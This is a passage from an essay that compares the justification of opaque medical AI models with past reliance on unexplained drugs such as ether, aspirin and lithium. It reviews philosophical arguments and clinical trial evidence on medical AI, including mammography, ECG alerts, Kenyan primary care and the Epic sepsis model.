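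In reply, Peters describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and justifies the diagnosis by pointing to protein deposits called amyloid plaques, her training on thousands of scans, and her excellent record. This seems a strong justification, even though we can't be sure the plaques led her to the diagnosis. Peters argues that an opaque model's diagnosis can be justified in much the same way. Software can highlight the part of the scan that mattered, and the developers can describe the model's training and record. They can also cover the highlighted part and see whether the model does worse, which is a more direct test than anyone can perform on the neuroradiologist.

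Relying on a model is like relying on an expert only when people can recognise what the model highlights. A neuroradiologist who sees plaques in the highlighted patch of a scan has a reason for the diagnosis that she can defend without the model, but she has no such reason if she sees nothing there. The models that recognise race from X-rays are an extreme example, since radiologists couldn't see what the models were responding to. Models have the most to offer when they detect something people can't, but the comparison with an expert is weakest in those cases.

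People also make judgements they can't explain. If a doctor has a hunch that she can't support with anything in the scan or the patient's history, her colleagues have only her track record to go on. They would probably want another test before they operated. A model's unexplained result should be held to the same standard as her hunch.

### Questioning a doctor and testing a model

If a surgeon recommends an operation, a colleague can ask whether he would still recommend it if the blood count were normal. The surgeon will give a reason with his answer, but he may be wrong about what he would do. With a model, the colleague can change the blood count and run the model again. This shows exactly how the output changes, but it gives no medical reason for the change. Duede points out that with an expert, unlike with a model, we don't normally have to work out the reasons from how she would answer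 other questions.

Doctors also have similar training and many of the same human limitations. If a radiologist reads 200 difficult scans well, her colleagues can safely assume that a brightly coloured sticker wouldn't make her see a toaster. They know roughly what she learned and how tired or hurried people go wrong, and hospitals have routines for catching such mistakes. Her colleagues can't assume as much about a model, so the same score on those scans is weaker evidence of how it will do on unusual ones.

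On the other hand, a model is much easier to test on a large number of cases. A radiologist who read 50 test scans a day would need 200 working days to get through 10,000, while a computer might do it overnight. If a source gets 90% of 100 test cases right, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. With 10,000 cases, it is about 0.6. Few patients could get figures that precise about their own doctor. But the figures apply only to the version tested, so a hospital has to test the model again whenever the developer changes it.

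A doctor knows that colleagues, patients and courts can hold her to account. If she is conscientious, concern for the patient may also lead her to look again at a scan that bothers her, or to admit that a case is beyond her expertise. A model has no such concern. The hospital can partly make up for this by giving someone the job of investigating the model's mistakes and the power to stop its use.

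A patient who doubts his doctor can get a second opinion from another doctor, whose mistakes will be at least partly different. But if the first opinion came from a model and he goes to another hospital that uses the same model, the second opinion may just repeat the first, and he may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

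## Whether drugs that no one could explain set a precedent

Doctors used ether, aspirin and lithium for decades while no one could explain how they worked, and lithium still has no agreed explanation. Few people think those doctors did anything wrong. If they were right, a hospital that relies on a well-tested model that no one can explain may be doing what doctors have long done. But doctors had quite different evidence for each drug, and some of it would not be good enough to justify relying on a model.

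### What doctors had instead of an explanation

On 16 October 1846 a Boston dentist, William Morton, gave ether to Edward Gilbert Abbott while a surgeon removed a tumour from Abbott's neck. Abbott said he had felt scraping but no pain. Within about two months, surgeons in London were using ether too. They could tell that it dulled pain without a randomised trial, because they had all seen patients go through operations before ether.

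Doctors took longer to learn the dangers of anaesthetics. They began using chloroform late in 1847, and in January 1848 fifteen-year-old Hannah Greener died after breathing it to have a toenail removed. If a drug kills one patient in 3,000, a surgeon who has used it 100 times has probably never seen it kill anyone. The physician John Snow studied such deaths and designed inhalers that gave a steadier dose. Anaesthetists still measure the strength of an inhaled drug by how patients respond, usually as the concentration at which half of them don't move when a surgeon cuts the skin.

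Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton separately noticed that the strongest anaesthetics are the ones that dissolve best in oil. For decades many scientists thought that anaesthetics worked by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also act on a protein with no fat around it. Researchers have since found several proteins in the nervous system that particular anaesthetics act on. In 2003 a team altered one of these proteins in mice, and two common anaesthetics no longer stopped the mice from pulling a foot away when it was pinched. After 180 years the explanation is still only partial, because people disagree about how such effects make someone unconscious.

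Aspirin nearly didn't reach patients. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made it in pure form on 10 August 1897. His colleague Arthur Eichengrün later said that the head of pharmacology, Heinrich Dreser, had blocked clinical studies because he thought the drug harmed the heart. Sneader (2000), in *The discovery of aspirin*, finds Eichengrün's account the most credible. Eichengrün tried aspirin himself, then gave some to another colleague, who got doctors to test it in secret. A dentist gave it to a man with a toothache, who said almost immediately that the pain had gone. Other doctors also reported good results, and Bayer relented. It registered the name in March 1899, according to Distillations' *Aspirin* (2009).

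This was weak evidence by modern standards, since a toothache may ease by itself and people who expect relief tend to report it. Still, patients could tell within an hour or so whether their pain had gone, and doctors could see this happen many times. Randomised trials later confirmed that aspirin relieves pain.

Writers disagree about when someone first explained how aspirin works. *The mechanism of action of aspirin* (2003) gives 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane found that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, which help to cause pain and inflammation. According to Distillations, researchers identified the enzyme involved, cyclooxygenase, in 1976. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain gives 1995. He may be thinking of Loll, Picot and Garavito's *The structural basis of aspirin activity inferred from the crystal structure* (1995), which shows how a close relative of aspirin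 plugs a channel in the enzyme. 1971 seems the best date because Vane could already say why aspirin relieves pain, and the later work filled in details. By 1971, people had been taking aspirin for at least 70 years.

The use of lithium to treat mania came from a mistaken theory. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that mania was connected with something poisonous in patients' urine. While investigating uric acid, he injected guinea pigs with its lithium salt, which dissolves easily, and they became calm. He then gave lithium to patients and published the results in 1949. All ten patients with mania improved, while those with schizophrenia or depression did not, according to *Is There Justification to Treat Neurodegenerative Disorders by Repurposing Drugs?* In *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (2025), Belmaker says one could call the discovery "a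 comedy of errors". He considers Cade's ideas about uric acid completely false, and points out that such injections cause painful ulcers, which would make any guinea pig less active.

Ten patients were enough to justify more research, but little else. Cardiologists were also recommending lithium chloride as a salt substitute for people with heart failure, some of whom died of lithium poisoning. In 1951 Edward Trautner and Charles Noack reported giving lithium to more than 100 psychiatric patients in Melbourne. *An Overview of the Effects of Lithium on Alzheimer’s Disease* credits them with introducing blood tests to measure the drug's level in every patient. Three years later Mogens Schou and colleagues in Denmark published a placebo-controlled trial, which *Psychotropic Medication of Acute Episodes of Mood Disorders* describes as the first double-blind trial of its kind for a psychiatric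 drug. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and for preventing further episodes in 1974.

Researchers now have many theories of how lithium steadies mood. Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025), in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, find that many studies point to its effects on two signalling systems inside cells, but the two reviewers don't think anyone has fully explained how the drug works. Belmaker notes that some epilepsy drugs and antipsychotics also work in bipolar disorder, and researchers have found no mechanism that all these drugs share with lithium.

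Doctors do know how the body gets rid of lithium. The kidneys handle it much as they handle sodium, so when someone is short of salt, the kidneys retain both, and the level of lithium in the blood rises. People with heart failure who were avoiding salt were therefore among the worst people to give it to. A psychiatrist who can't say why lithium calms mania still knows much of what she needs to know to use it safely, so she can warn a patient about dehydration or about drugs that make the kidneys retain lithium.

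### Explanations that misled doctors

Dreser's belief about aspirin and the heart kept a useful drug from patients for a while. Other plausible explanations led doctors to harm people.

In 1894 the American surgeon William Halsted described radical mastectomy, an operation for breast cancer that removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. He believed that breast cancer spreads outwards from the tumour in an orderly way, so a surgeon who cuts widely enough can remove all of it. The operation disfigured women and often left them with a swollen arm, but it made sense on this theory, and American surgeons were still doing it in the early 1970s.

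Bernard Fisher and colleagues began a randomised trial in 1971. Among 1,079 women with no obvious cancer in the armpit, some had a radical mastectomy and others had only the breast removed, with or without radiotherapy. After 25 years, survival did not differ significantly between the groups. Fisher thought that cancer cells had already travelled elsewhere in the body by the time of the operation. If so, removing more of the chest could not have helped.

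The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested an even more convincing explanation. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so many doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The investigators first gave patients the drugs and kept only those whose extra beats became much less frequent. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, after an average of ten months of treatment, and published the full results in 1991.

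| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. They also suppressed the extra beats, as doctors expected, and the investigators had selected patients in whom they did this well. Doctors watching the heart monitor would have thought the treatment was succeeding, and could have learned otherwise only by counting deaths.

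### Lemons and limes

The history of scurvy shows that not knowing how a treatment works can do harm. The disease killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. In May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, took twelve sailors with scurvy and gave each pair a different remedy. One pair got two oranges and a lemon every day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two was fit for duty and the other was recovering well. Vinegar and dilute sulphuric acid did little.

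The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice to its sailors in 1795, and scurvy became rare. In the 1860s it switched to limes, which British colonies in the West Indies could supply. Many people thought that acid prevented scurvy, and lime juice is just as acidic as lemon juice. Other acids hadn't worked on Lind's sailors, but no one had a better idea of what to look for.

Lime juice has less vitamin C than lemon juice, and the way suppliers stored and processed it destroyed much of that. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had made voyages too short for most sailors to develop scurvy. The disease came back on polar expeditions. Many men on the British Arctic Expedition of 1875 fell ill although their ships carried lime juice. The men who pulled the sledges had mostly left the juice behind, so people could still argue about the cause. Some doctors gave up on citrus and blamed tainted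 tinned meat.

Someone who knew about vitamin C could have warned the navy before it bought any limes, but a good test would have revealed the problem too. In 1918 Harriette Chick and colleagues in London fed lemon and lime juice to animals and found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was nearly useless. Chemists didn't identify vitamin C until the early 1930s.

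The navy's mistake was to assume that evidence about one juice applied to another. A hospital that replaces one version of a model with another can avoid this mistake by testing the new version, even if no one can explain why it works. But someone has to recognize that the change is big enough to need a test, and the navy failed to do so because its theory made the change of juice look harmless.

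### London's argument from drugs

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already accepts the kind of ignorance that worries people about opaque models. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Doctors are right to use some treatments that no one can explain, such as lithium.
2. They are right because people have tested these treatments carefully in patients.
3. Opaque models are like these treatments in the relevant respect, since people can find out by testing that a model works without knowing how.
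4. Therefore careful testing is enough to justify using an opaque model.

London contrasts medicine with bridge building. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because she knows nearly everything that affects it, such as the strength of the steel and the weight of the traffic. Medical knowledge has too many gaps for this kind of explanation. London points out that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though each had some theory behind it. He also mentions a trial in which researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it, but more of the people taking the supplements got it. He thinks doctors should believe a good trial over a theory when the two disagree.

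He wants developers to test a model on several sets of patients and compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure something patients care about. He wants regulators to allow its use only for the tasks it has been shown to do well, and hospitals to keep checking it. Neither ether in 1846 nor aspirin in 1899 would have met these requirements. People could accept those two on weaker evidence because the benefit was quick and obvious. A model that predicts who will die within five years is more like lithium, which needed controlled trials to show that it kept patients well.

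Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, accept the comparison between models and drugs where only health is at stake. If doctors may prescribe a drug without knowing how it works, they say, it seems that doctors could rely on a generally reliable model too. They think opacity still matters to patients who want to make their own choices, and to anyone who wants to know why another patient got treatment first. Other critics reject the comparison even where only health is at stake.

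### What a doctor knows when she prescribes lithium

In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) argues that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows much more than one who follows an opaque model. She can't say how lithium works, but she knows she chose it because her patient has bipolar disorder and patients like him did better on it in trials. If he were much older than anyone in those trials, she could take that into account. A doctor using an opaque model may get a recommendation with a probability of success, but she can't tell which facts about her patient led to it.

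Chan has noticed that "unexplained" can apply to how a treatment works or to why it was chosen. With lithium, people can explain the choice but not how the drug works. With a model it is often the other way round. If a model recommends insulin, any physiologist can explain what insulin does, but perhaps no one can explain why the model recommended it for this patient. So accepting drugs whose workings no one could explain doesn't automatically set a precedent for accepting recommendations whose reasons no one can explain.

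London's side can reply that a doctor's reasons for choosing lithium are fairly crude. Belmaker describes the BALANCE trial, in which 41% of patients on lithium stayed free of further episodes, compared with 31% on another drug, valproate. The trial found no patient characteristics that predicted who would do well. So a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium knows that it helps people with this diagnosis on average, but not whether it will help her patient. A doctor could know something similar about a model if a trial had shown that patients like hers do better when doctors follow its advice.

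In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI needs to be explainable and found no consensus. They answer Chan that a doctor can compare her patient's age and ethnicity with those of the people in a model's training data, just as she would with the participants in a drug trial. This is true, but such a comparison wouldn't have revealed that the collapsed-lung model did badly on patients without treatment tubes.

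Chan thinks a doctor may use one of these models as a "co-pilot", the way a writer uses a spellchecker, if she can then confirm its suggestion herself. For example, she might ask what to do for a patient with an unusual infection, get the name of a drug she had forgotten, and look up its trials. Chan also allows other uses for desperately ill patients who have little to lose and give their consent. But he objects to following a recommendation that the doctor can't confirm when an ordinary alternative is available.

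He expects many of the most attractive recommendations to be of this kind. A model could combine fragments of data from hundreds of studies and suggest a drug that no one has tested for the patient's illness. If the doctor looks up the trials, she will find only that the drug works for something else. She is in a much worse position than a doctor prescribing lithium. Chan's argument is strong here, because London's first two premises concern treatments that people have tested. It is weaker against a model that chooses among established treatments and has itself done well in a trial.

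### Whether the results carry over to other hospitals

Another objection is that doctors can learn more about patients elsewhere from a drug trial than from a model trial. In a version that Blackman and Veerapen quote, doctors often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary practice, but a model can do badly even at another hospital in the same city because of distribution shift. The passage's example is a model for detecting eye disease that couldn't grade many photographs from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

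The difference is reasonable because an aspirin tablet contains the same chemical everywhere, and human bodies are much alike. A model's output depends on the patient's body, but also on the camera, the person holding it, the lighting in the clinic and the way the hospital keeps its records, all of which vary from place to place.

But drugs don't always work as well in new settings either. Vaccines against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in children, prevent most serious cases in rich countries but only about half in some poor ones. London adds that patients in ordinary clinics are often older or sicker than those in trials, so doctors have to guess how far a result applies to them. Blackman and Veerapen argue that when a model fails in a new setting, the fault lies with the model and its training data. People can find such faults if developers are open about how they built and tested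 the model. An explanation of each output wouldn't guarantee that the model worked elsewhere, since a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation.

Before any patient depends on a model, a hospital can also run it on last year's scans and compare its outputs with what doctors later found, a check that isn't possible with a new drug. A cautious hospital could then run the model on current patients for a few months without showing doctors the results. This wouldn't show whether patients would benefit, but it would probably have exposed the lighting problem within days.

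So this objection doesn't defeat London's argument, but it changes what "careful testing" requires. One large trial may be enough for a drug used all over the world, but a model requires some evidence from each hospital that uses it.

### A new claim for every patient

A drug is also a single treatment, so a trial of aspirin for headaches tests one claim, that aspirin relieves headaches, and every later prescription relies on that claim. But each recommendation from a model is a new claim about a particular patient. The man in the doctor's office is advised to have exploratory surgery because of his own combination of symptoms, and possibly no one in the trial had that combination. On this view, a trial of the model did not test the claim he has to act on.

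London's side can answer that a randomised trial tests a policy, such as "do what the model recommends", and not each recommendation. Medicine already works this way in simpler cases, such as blood tests. A blood test also gives a new result for each patient, and we don't run a separate trial for each result. We find out how good the test is and then trust it within its range.

This is a good answer for a model that makes one kind of claim, such as whether a lung has collapsed. It is less convincing when a model can recommend almost anything, because a good average can hide a few terrible recommendations. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 patients to ordinary care and 1,000 to a model. For 980 patients in each group the model's recommendation is a familiar one, and for the other 20 it is very unusual. (In the ordinary-care group, the researchers run the model but don't show anyone the output.)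 The deaths might be as follows:

| Model's recommendation | Deaths under ordinary care | Deaths when doctors follow the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar (980 patients) | 98 | 73 |
| Unusual (20 patients) | 2 | 7 |
| All (1,000 patients) | 100 | 80 |

The researchers could report that the model cut deaths by a fifth. But a patient who gets an unusual recommendation may be more than three times as likely to die if his doctor follows it. Even if the researchers think to look at these patients separately, 7 deaths against 2 in groups of 20 could easily be chance, so they couldn't be sure anything was wrong.

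Drug trials can also hide harm to small groups, and doctors accept this. But a model, unlike a drug, can invent a new treatment for the next patient. A hospital could make a model more like a drug by letting it choose only among treatments already tested for the patient's condition. Any untested treatment it suggested would go to a doctor as an idea to investigate. The hospital would lose some of the unexpected discoveries that make these models attractive, at least until someone had tested them.

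### Whether trials are enough

London's second premise is that testing alone can justify a treatment. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson challenged this in 2007 with what is now called the *Russo–Williamson thesis*. They argued that to establish that one thing causes another in medicine, people normally need both evidence that the effect is more common when the cause is present, which a trial can provide, and evidence that some mechanism connects the two.

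A trial of prayer shows why someone might think we should accept a result only if we can see how it could be true. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici reported that he had randomly divided 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections into two groups and had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had statistically significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays. But the prayers took place in 2000, and all the patients had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996. Hardly anyone concluded that prayer works backwards in time, because we know of no way that it could.

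Suppose a positive trial result is 20 times as likely if a treatment works as if it doesn't. If one in ten new drugs works, the odds that a new drug works are 1 to 9 before the trial, and a positive result raises them to 20 to 9, or a 69% chance. If we think there is one chance in a million that prayer can change the past, the same result raises it to only about one in 50,000. What we know about mechanisms affects the odds we start with, and therefore how much a trial can persuade us.

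Critics of the thesis reply that doctors established the benefits of aspirin and anaesthesia without knowing the mechanisms. Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, has stressed that reasoning about mechanisms often goes wrong, and CAST is one of the standard examples. Defenders could answer that doctors in that case never had good evidence for the whole mechanism. Doctors knew that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but they only assumed that this would prevent deaths.

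The dispute is smaller than it looks. Phyllis Illari, who has defended a version of the thesis, argued in 2011 that it requires evidence that a mechanism exists, which can fall well short of knowing the details. On this reading, Schou didn't need to know how lithium worked. He knew that patients swallowed it, that it reached their blood and that chemicals can affect the brain, so he could reasonably think there was some mechanism. A large, careful trial is also evidence of a mechanism, because it makes chance and bias less likely explanations of the result. If the thesis required the details, no one could have established before 1971 that aspirin relieves pain, which is hard to believe.

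The weaker reading seems right, and an opaque model can satisfy it. People would need evidence that something about the lung itself affects the collapsed-lung model's output. They could get this without finding out how the model recognises a collapsed lung, either by covering the treatment tubes in the images or by testing the model only on patients who had never had a tube. The model that was supposed to identify criminals from their faces is more like the prayer trial, and its high score should make us suspect the test.

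### Intellectual debt

London's argument considers treatments and models one at a time. Jonathan Zittrain worries that unexplained answers can become dangerous together even when each is tolerable separately. He uses the term *intellectual debt* for what people take on when they use an answer now and leave the explanation for later. Like borrowing money, this can be sensible. He says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because no one knew how it worked, and researchers did eventually explain how aspirin works.

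Drugs that did well in their own trials can still be dangerous together. Someone who takes lithium may also take ibuprofen for a sore back. Ibuprofen can make the kidneys retain lithium, which may then reach a poisonous level. Doctors can warn patients about this because they know how the kidneys handle lithium. If no one knew anything about either drug, people would have to find such problems by trying combinations. Ten drugs make 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty make more than a million, too many to test.

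Zittrain thinks models will interact too, since one model's output often becomes part of another's input. In his example from 2011, which involved no machine learning, two Amazon booksellers used simple rules to price the same book about flies. One charged 99.83% of the other's price, while the other charged 127.059% of the first one's. Each rule makes sense by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27% every round. At one round a day, a $50 book would pass $1.7 million in about six weeks, and the biologist Michael Eisen found the cheaper copy on sale for about that much.

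Something similar could happen in a hospital. Suppose a model that predicts which patients will become critically ill has learned to rate patients on strong antibiotics as high risk, because doctors used to give these drugs only to very sick people. The hospital then adds a model that detects early signs of infection. Each model has passed its own tests, but no one has tested them together. Doctors start giving these drugs to many patients who are only slightly ill, and the older model rates those patients as high risk, so they fill intensive care beds that others need.

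People noticed the price of the book because it was absurd, but they might not notice a risk score that was ten points too high. Opacity makes this worse, because staff who don't know that the older model's scores depend on antibiotic use have no reason to check it when prescribing habits change. The continued testing London demands would help only if someone rechecks each model whenever the hospital introduces another one that might affect it.

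Zittrain proposes that we keep a record of where we rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers can work first on those that matter most. A hospital could start with a list of its models, showing what information each uses and what its outputs influence. The staff could then see that two models are connected without understanding how either works.

An explanation doesn't remove the need for tests. Researchers learned that aspirin works by blocking an enzyme involved in inflammation, and that it also blocks another that helps protect the stomach. Drug companies used this knowledge to design painkillers that would act mainly on the first enzyme and spare the stomach. One of them, Vioxx, sold very well until 2004, when its maker withdrew it because a trial had found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

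## How opaque models have performed in medicine

London wants models to be tested in trials that measure outcomes patients care about, but few have been. Most studies compare a model's outputs with labels on old cases. Many of the trials that put a model into daily use measure how much disease doctors detect rather than what later happens to patients.

### Reading mammograms

One of the largest trials, MASAI, took place in Sweden, where clinics regularly invite women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two radiologists normally read each one. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with an AI model. The model marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists found 29%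 more cancers with the model and did 44% less reading.

Finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These tend to be aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results, which fit with the trial's earlier count of cancers found at screening:

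| | With the model | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra cancers didn't come at the price of noticeably more false alarms.

The difference of 11 could easily be chance, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The rate of interval cancers with the model was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial aimed to show that the model didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. A hospital short of radiologists can take this as good evidence that the model saves work without causing many more missed cancers, but it can't yet claim that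 the model prevents them.

The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Radiologists using the model found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were found in the following two years, leaving 65 more in the model's group overall. The groups were randomised and should have had about the same number of cancers, so luck may explain part of the difference. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some perhaps never. Finding a cancer that would never have been noticed raises the sensitivity figure, but the woman gets treatment she didn't need. No one knows yet whether fewer women in the model's group will die of breast cancer.

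A radiologist also read every mammogram in the trial and could judge any spot the model marked, so the women were not relying only on an unexplained output. They relied on the model most when it gave a low score, because then no second radiologist checked for what the first had missed.

### Trials that counted deaths

Doctors are less able to check a model that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested one on 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan, treated by 39 doctors. For half of the patients, chosen at random, the doctor received the model's report, with a warning if the risk score was higher than that of 95% of a reference population. Within 90 days, 3.6% of these patients died, compared with 4.3%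 of the others, a difference of about one death for every 140 patients.

The death rate was 17% lower with the warnings, but the confidence interval ran from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit might be tiny. The benefit appeared mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose death rate was 31% lower and who received more intensive care. Because only these patients triggered warnings, this pattern is stronger evidence that the warnings caused the benefit.

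No one can say exactly what the model responds to in an ECG, and Lin and colleagues write that it isn't fully clear how the warnings reduced deaths. Among the high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart disease with warnings and 2.4% without. But those patients made up only about a tenth of the total, so heart deaths account for roughly a third of the difference in deaths overall. Perhaps the warnings mostly drew doctors' attention to people who were very ill for various reasons. A hospital with similar patients could still reasonably accept that the warnings help, much as psychiatrists accepted lithium. But it should wait for a second trial, because the benefit was only just statistically significant and many of the researchers could profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system buy the model. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review,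 included no other randomised trial that reported fewer deaths as its main result.

Another ECG trial, of a model that detects when the heart is pumping weakly, had a different outcome. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports that 4.3% of patients died with the model and 4.5% without it, a difference well within chance. Doctors ordered an ultrasound of the heart, which can confirm the problem, for about 17% of patients in each group, and even an accurate warning can't help patients if it doesn't change what their doctors do.

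*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports a trial with 21,603 stroke patients at 77 Chinese hospitals. The trial randomly assigned some hospitals to receive software that analysed brain scans, suggested the cause of the stroke and recommended treatments from guidelines. Patients at those hospitals had fewer new strokes, heart attacks and other serious vascular events over the next three months. But the staff knew which group they were in, and doctors could check the treatment advice against the guidelines. The benefit may have come largely from reminding doctors to do what they already knew they should.

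Other trials measured intermediate results that could lead to better health. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes one with 43,234 patients, in which ECG alerts for heart attacks cut the median time from arriving at the hospital to having the artery opened from 96 minutes to 82. In another, doctors checked 1,232 women for pregnancy-related heart failure and found a weakly pumping heart in 4.1% of those examined with an AI stethoscope and ECG, compared with 2.0% of those given ordinary care. Doctors have good independent evidence that opening an artery sooner saves lives. Finding twice as many weak hearts helps only if early treatment improves the health of the extra women found, which detection rates don't measure.

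Without random assignment, a model can easily look better than it is. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that among patients for whom a model raised an alert, 1.06% of those whose doctors responded within 24 hours had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone could review him, might be counted among the rest, which would exaggerate the model's benefit. Four South Korean hospitals have finished enrolling patients in a randomised trial of a similar model. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* says the trial's first results should be ready for submission in 2027.

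### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training. Its software includes a language model that reads the officer's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. An early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with access to the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every clinician who answered a survey said the model had improved the care they gave.

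Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then studied patient outcomes in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the model between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) treated with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) treated without it.

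After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because they had randomised officers, not patients, so each clinic's patients could be split unevenly between the groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the model's group and only 401 to the other. The trial didn't find a reliable difference with or without the adjustment.

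A panel of experts rated the records more highly when officers had used the model. The odds that the panel judged a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high. The University of Birmingham reported this finding under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But the model made little or no difference to whether patients got better, which is their reason for going to a clinic.

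At least two explanations could reconcile the results. Treatment failed for only about one patient in 50, so better plans had few chances to prevent a failure, and a much larger trial might detect a small benefit. Or the model may have improved the notes more than the care. For example, the trial found no clear difference in whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics, or in how officers diagnosed and treated high blood pressure.

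### Faults that good test results hid

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate was a neural network. The researchers also used the same data to train a model made of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care.

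The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that no one had noticed, so they decided not to use it on patients. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, described the case with colleagues in a 2015 paper, which also presented an interpretable model that let doctors see how asthma affected its predictions and correct that effect.

Testing the network on patients held back from training would not have exposed the fault, because those with asthma had also received intensive care. People found the fault by inspecting a different model and knowing how the hospital worked. A programmer who knew nothing about asthma could have read the rule without noticing a problem.

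London denies that the network was biased. It predicted who would die under the usual care, and patients with asthma really were less likely to die. Doctors could have used its predictions to find patients who needed more than the usual care, but it would have been a mistake to use them to decide who could go without that care. London sees this as another reason to use a model only for the exact decision it was tested for.

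London seems right about where the mistake lay. A randomised trial of sending low-risk patients home might also have revealed it, but only if it included enough asthmatic patients, some of whom might have died. Reading the rule revealed the mistake without putting anyone at risk. To follow London's advice, people also have to realise that predicting deaths and deciding who needs a hospital bed are different tasks, and the strange rule about asthma helped them do so.

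The best-known recent failure was a sepsis warning model from Epic, which makes record-keeping software for many American hospitals. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

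A later Michigan study, published in 2024, helps explain how such a model could look much better in other tests. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted all the scores from a patient's stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. It fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model seems to have relied heavily on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as the collapsed-lung model relied on treatment tubes.

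*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) cites the Epic model in arguing that high-risk systems should be interpretable. But the version that Wong tested was a form of logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, which adds up weighted factors. Epic kept its workings largely secret, but they were not opaque, so its outputs count as explained results. Testing in a hospital revealed the fault, and knowing when doctors order blood cultures helped people understand it. Someone might have become suspicious earlier, though, if Epic had published the model's inputs.

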